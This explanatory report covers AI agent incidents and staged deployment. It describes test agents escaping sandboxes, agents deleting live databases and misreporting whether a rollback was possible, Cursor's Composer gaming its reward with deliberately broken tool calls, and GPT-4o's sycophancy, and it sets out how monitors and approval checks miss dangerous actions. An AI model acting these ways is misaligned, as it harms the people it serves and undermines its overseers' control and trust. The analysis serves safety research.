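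The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw about 1,300 full records. But OpenAI set the questions and dates, and could remove non-public information. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their report is good evidence of what the tested agents did and wrote, but it doesn't cover how training had shaped those agents.

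METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to records and staff. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests of agents had found no sign of attacks on outsiders.

### A description of a sandbox is not isolation

In Anthropic's four incidents, telling the models they had no internet access gave no protection. It may even have done harm by giving the models a reason to dismiss what they saw. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction like this still applies if someone misconfigures the machine, which would make a claim of no access false.

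Better wording helps only up to a point. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own steps came in between. A run can last thousands of steps, so a rule given at the start may have little effect by the end.

Actual isolation is stronger, but the OpenAI case shows that capable agents can break it. Anthropic's new rules therefore ask partners not only to isolate the test but also to check the connection before every test, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and use a monitor that can end a run. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states the underlying principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

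Removing the pressure to break out also helps. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added command that let it end a broken task without penalty. When the replay started at the point where the model's target went down, the model used the command within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. The command seems to work best before a model has started looking for alternatives.

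### Does artificial training teach models to ignore consequences?

Software agents learn mostly in artificial settings, where purchases charge nobody and deleted accounts had no owner. The reward reflects only the consequences that the builders included. A model might therefore learn that any action is acceptable in a fake setting, and act the same way in real systems that look fake.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts in training by reasoning that it was in a sandbox. In one task, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card on these grounds. It used this justification in about one in 4,000 training episodes, and these were concentrated in computer tasks where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable.

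But the habit became rarer during training, when it should have become more common if training had rewarded it. In the affected types of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 ended its training with a higher rate, 0.21%, but did far less harm in the replication. Anthropic found no single root cause.

There is better evidence for a related claim, that rewarding cheating makes models more reckless. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 faulty tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so. This shows that the effects of bad rewards can spread to new situations, but not that artificial settings are harmful when the rewards are sound.

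Training in artificial settings can also reduce the problem. Anthropic took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a ten-point scale where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls that decision a mistake.

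The idea also can't explain every incident. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. For Mythos 5, the idea remains a plausible partial cause, but the evidence is weak. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same artificial tasks, reducing only one copy's reward when it harms simulated bystanders, and then comparing how the two treat outsiders. They would have to run the comparison in a simulation that neither copy could recognise as one.

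## How can a software agent be given real authority in stages?

Tests miss some faults, and capable agents can get past the barriers around a test, so a company that puts an agent to work has to expect mistakes nobody has seen before. In staged deployment, the company gives the agent a little real authority, checks the results, and extends that authority only if the results are good enough.

### From replay to wider use

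Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. A typical sequence has six stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of known failures | Answers old cases that once went wrong | Whether old mistakes have come back | New kinds of mistake |
| Read-only operation | Reads live cases and records what it would have paid, as in shadow mode | How often it disagrees with staff | How customers would respond |
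| Actions needing approval | Proposes refunds for a person to approve | Which proposals staff reject, and why | What would happen without the approver |
| Reversible actions within a limit | Gives small amounts of store credit that the shop can cancel | Mistakes that approvers overlooked | How it handles larger sums |
| A small share of live work | Handles 1% of cases alone, with the old process ready to take over | Effects on costs and complaints | Rare mistakes |
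| Wider use | Handles most cases | Rare mistakes and organised fraud | Effects that take months to appear |

An agent can pass the first stage because engineers have patched the old cases one by one, so keeping some failures hidden from them gives a fairer test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test of the automatic check that guards Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

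Read-only operation can also cause harm. An agent that can read customer records and open web pages could leak a customer's address by including it in a search.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It defines each level of authority by listing the tools the agent can use to read, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. The review found fairly strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less for the later stages, where agents change settings or work without approval and mistakes do the most harm.

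### The most a refund agent can lose

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 refund requests a day. It gives the agent 1% of them, limits each refund to $50, and usually notices errors after two days. In the worst case, the agent wrongly pays the full $50 every time:

largest loss = cases per day × agent's share × limit per case × days until someone reacts

= 10,000 × 0.01 × $50 × 2 = $10,000

The four factors multiply, so halving any of them halves the loss.

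| Change to the original plan | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| The agent gets 10% of cases | $100,000 |
| The agent gets every case | $1,000,000 |
| The limit falls to $20 per case | $4,000 |
| There is no limit, and the dearest order costs $800 | $160,000 |
| Staff react after six hours | $1,250 |
| The payment system also stops the agent at $1,500 a day | $3,000 |

The last change, a daily cap in the payment system, is attractive because it works even if the other assumptions fail. It limits losses from problems the formula doesn't cover, such as a fault that pays the same customer five times or fraudsters who keep reopening their cases until they reach the agent.

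The shop also has to hold each stage for longer than it takes to notice errors. If it gives the agent 1% of cases on the first day and 10% on the second, the agent will have handled 1,100 cases before anyone notices the first day's errors. The shop could then lose up to $55,000.

A small share also makes rare errors harder to find. If the agent makes a wrong payment in one case out of 1,000, there is only an 18% chance that one will occur among the 200 cases it handles in two days. By the rule of three, to rule out a higher error rate, the shop would have to check every case for a month, about 3,000 at 100 a day, and find no errors.

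The formula counts only money wrongly paid out. A wrongly refused refund costs the shop nothing at first, but it may leave a customer unable to pay the rent, and a spending limit does not prevent that.

### Which digital actions can a company undo?

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Nothing, if nobody has seen it |
| Sending an email | No, but it can send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
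| Deleting a backup | Only if another copy exists | Lost data, and work stopped in the meantime |
| Publishing a post | It can remove the original | Copies, screenshots and readers' reactions |

Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that depends partly on this. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

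Whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is carried out. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had a login problem during a routine task, searched local files for another way in, and found an access key with very broad powers. It then deleted the database and its backups with one command. PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on the website. But the same deletion took effect immediately when made through Railway's programming interface, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the interface.

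Railway recovered the data, but the deletion had already caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Particle.news reports that rental firms had to reconstruct their bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Restoring a record doesn't make up for the hours people spent working without it, or help a customer who has already left without a car.

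An agent's account of what it can undo is unreliable. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions to wait for approval. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses changes to the database.

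Both cases suggest putting limits in the systems an agent uses, not only in its instructions. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating live databases from development databases. The equivalent for the refund agent is an access key that can't authorise a payment above $50.

Some losses are not recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

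### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring a person's approval may give less protection against irreversible actions than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would accept nearly all of them too.

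Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, a 13.6% detection rate is too low for a company to rely on frequent approvals as its main protection. If refund staff did no better, they would let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous proposals.

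Human approval may work better when the agent asks for it less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented. They probably rejected some for reasons other than danger, but they were evidently reading the plans.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they happen. It blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers caught only six that it missed. However, Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and auto mode did worse in the company's earlier test on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but read too much into a vague request, such as treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic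 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

With experience, many users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. jc-aiwiki's summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that, among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Some of the extra freedom may therefore reflect improvements in the agent's work as well as users' growing trust.

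Interrupting an agent helps only if it acts slowly enough or its actions can be reversed. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person who took five seconds to react would lose more than 2,000 files. A limit on deletions per minute would take effect sooner.

### Shops run by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People did the physical work, and its email tool couldn't send real emails.

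Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave others away. It let customers talk it into discounts, announced that it would stop giving them, and started again within days. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. One morning it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs already had a simulated vending business for testing models, but Anthropic says simulations have limits, which is partly why it ran the real one.

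In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models ran the shop with better tools, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so every purchase went through a person.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager to control its generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. This is a reason to limit the total value the refund agent can give away, because a limit on cash refunds alone might lead it to offer more vouchers.

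The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks it shared many of the same weaknesses. The two also talked to each other at length. By contrast, the automatic check in Claude Code is given only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic found that the check performed worse when it was also given the agent's written text and tool results. So a second model can be a useful approver, but it helps to withhold the first model's explanations from it.

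Testing with friendly users is also incomplete. Anthropic's staff tried many tricks on Claudius, then gradually lost interest, so the company handed the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. The reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A trial with a small share of customers has the same weakness if none of them is trying to cheat.

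Andon Labs has since opened a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna manages human staff. In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. Decisions like this should probably require human approval however well an agent performs, because reinstating a worker doesn't undo weeks without wages.

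Small businesses also produce evidence slowly. A Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona makes fewer than ten sales on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). At that rate, it would take at least 300 days to collect 3,000 cases, the number the refund agent could handle in a month.

### Training on how users react

Live use can also train the agent. Real customers then replace simulated ones, which tend to be too cooperative. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done this on a large scale.

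Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

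so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In a trial that compared versions on different users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

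Composer also found two ways to get a better reward without doing better work. One arose because Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. As an invented example, suppose success gives a reward of 1, failure gives −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying gives −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

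In the other case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Giving Tab zero reward for silence was useful because unwanted suggestions distract programmers, but much the same feature let Composer avoid work. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, because real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't. That is plausible when the failure is obvious, such as code that doesn't run, but less convincing when users can't see the harm or enjoy the behaviour that causes it.

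Frequent updates also make staged deployment harder. If the refund agent changed every five hours and staff noticed errors after two days, about nine newer versions would have followed the faulty one. The shop would then have to work out which version caused the problem.

### How users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

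The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked helpful by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins on the main reward alone, but if the company adds user approval at equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 15 to 13. In this example, the flattering reply wins whenever approval has more than half the weight of the main reward.

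Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

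The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first tried the model on a small group, but the trial mainly measured whether people liked it, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and how much they used it. Training had just rewarded the model for one of those signals. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have detected advice that pleased people and harmed them. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The refund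 shop would make the same mistake if it rewarded its agent for customer satisfaction and then judged the trial by that measure, since customers are happy to receive money they aren't owed.

The speed of the release made the failure larger. OpenAI extended the update to everyone in about a day, but needed about two days after the release to recognise the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Restoring the old model stopped the bad advice but couldn't undo anything people had already done because of it.

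OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let behavioural problems block a release, even when other results look good. It also planned an extra trial stage for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users do, but they are unlikely to include people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis.
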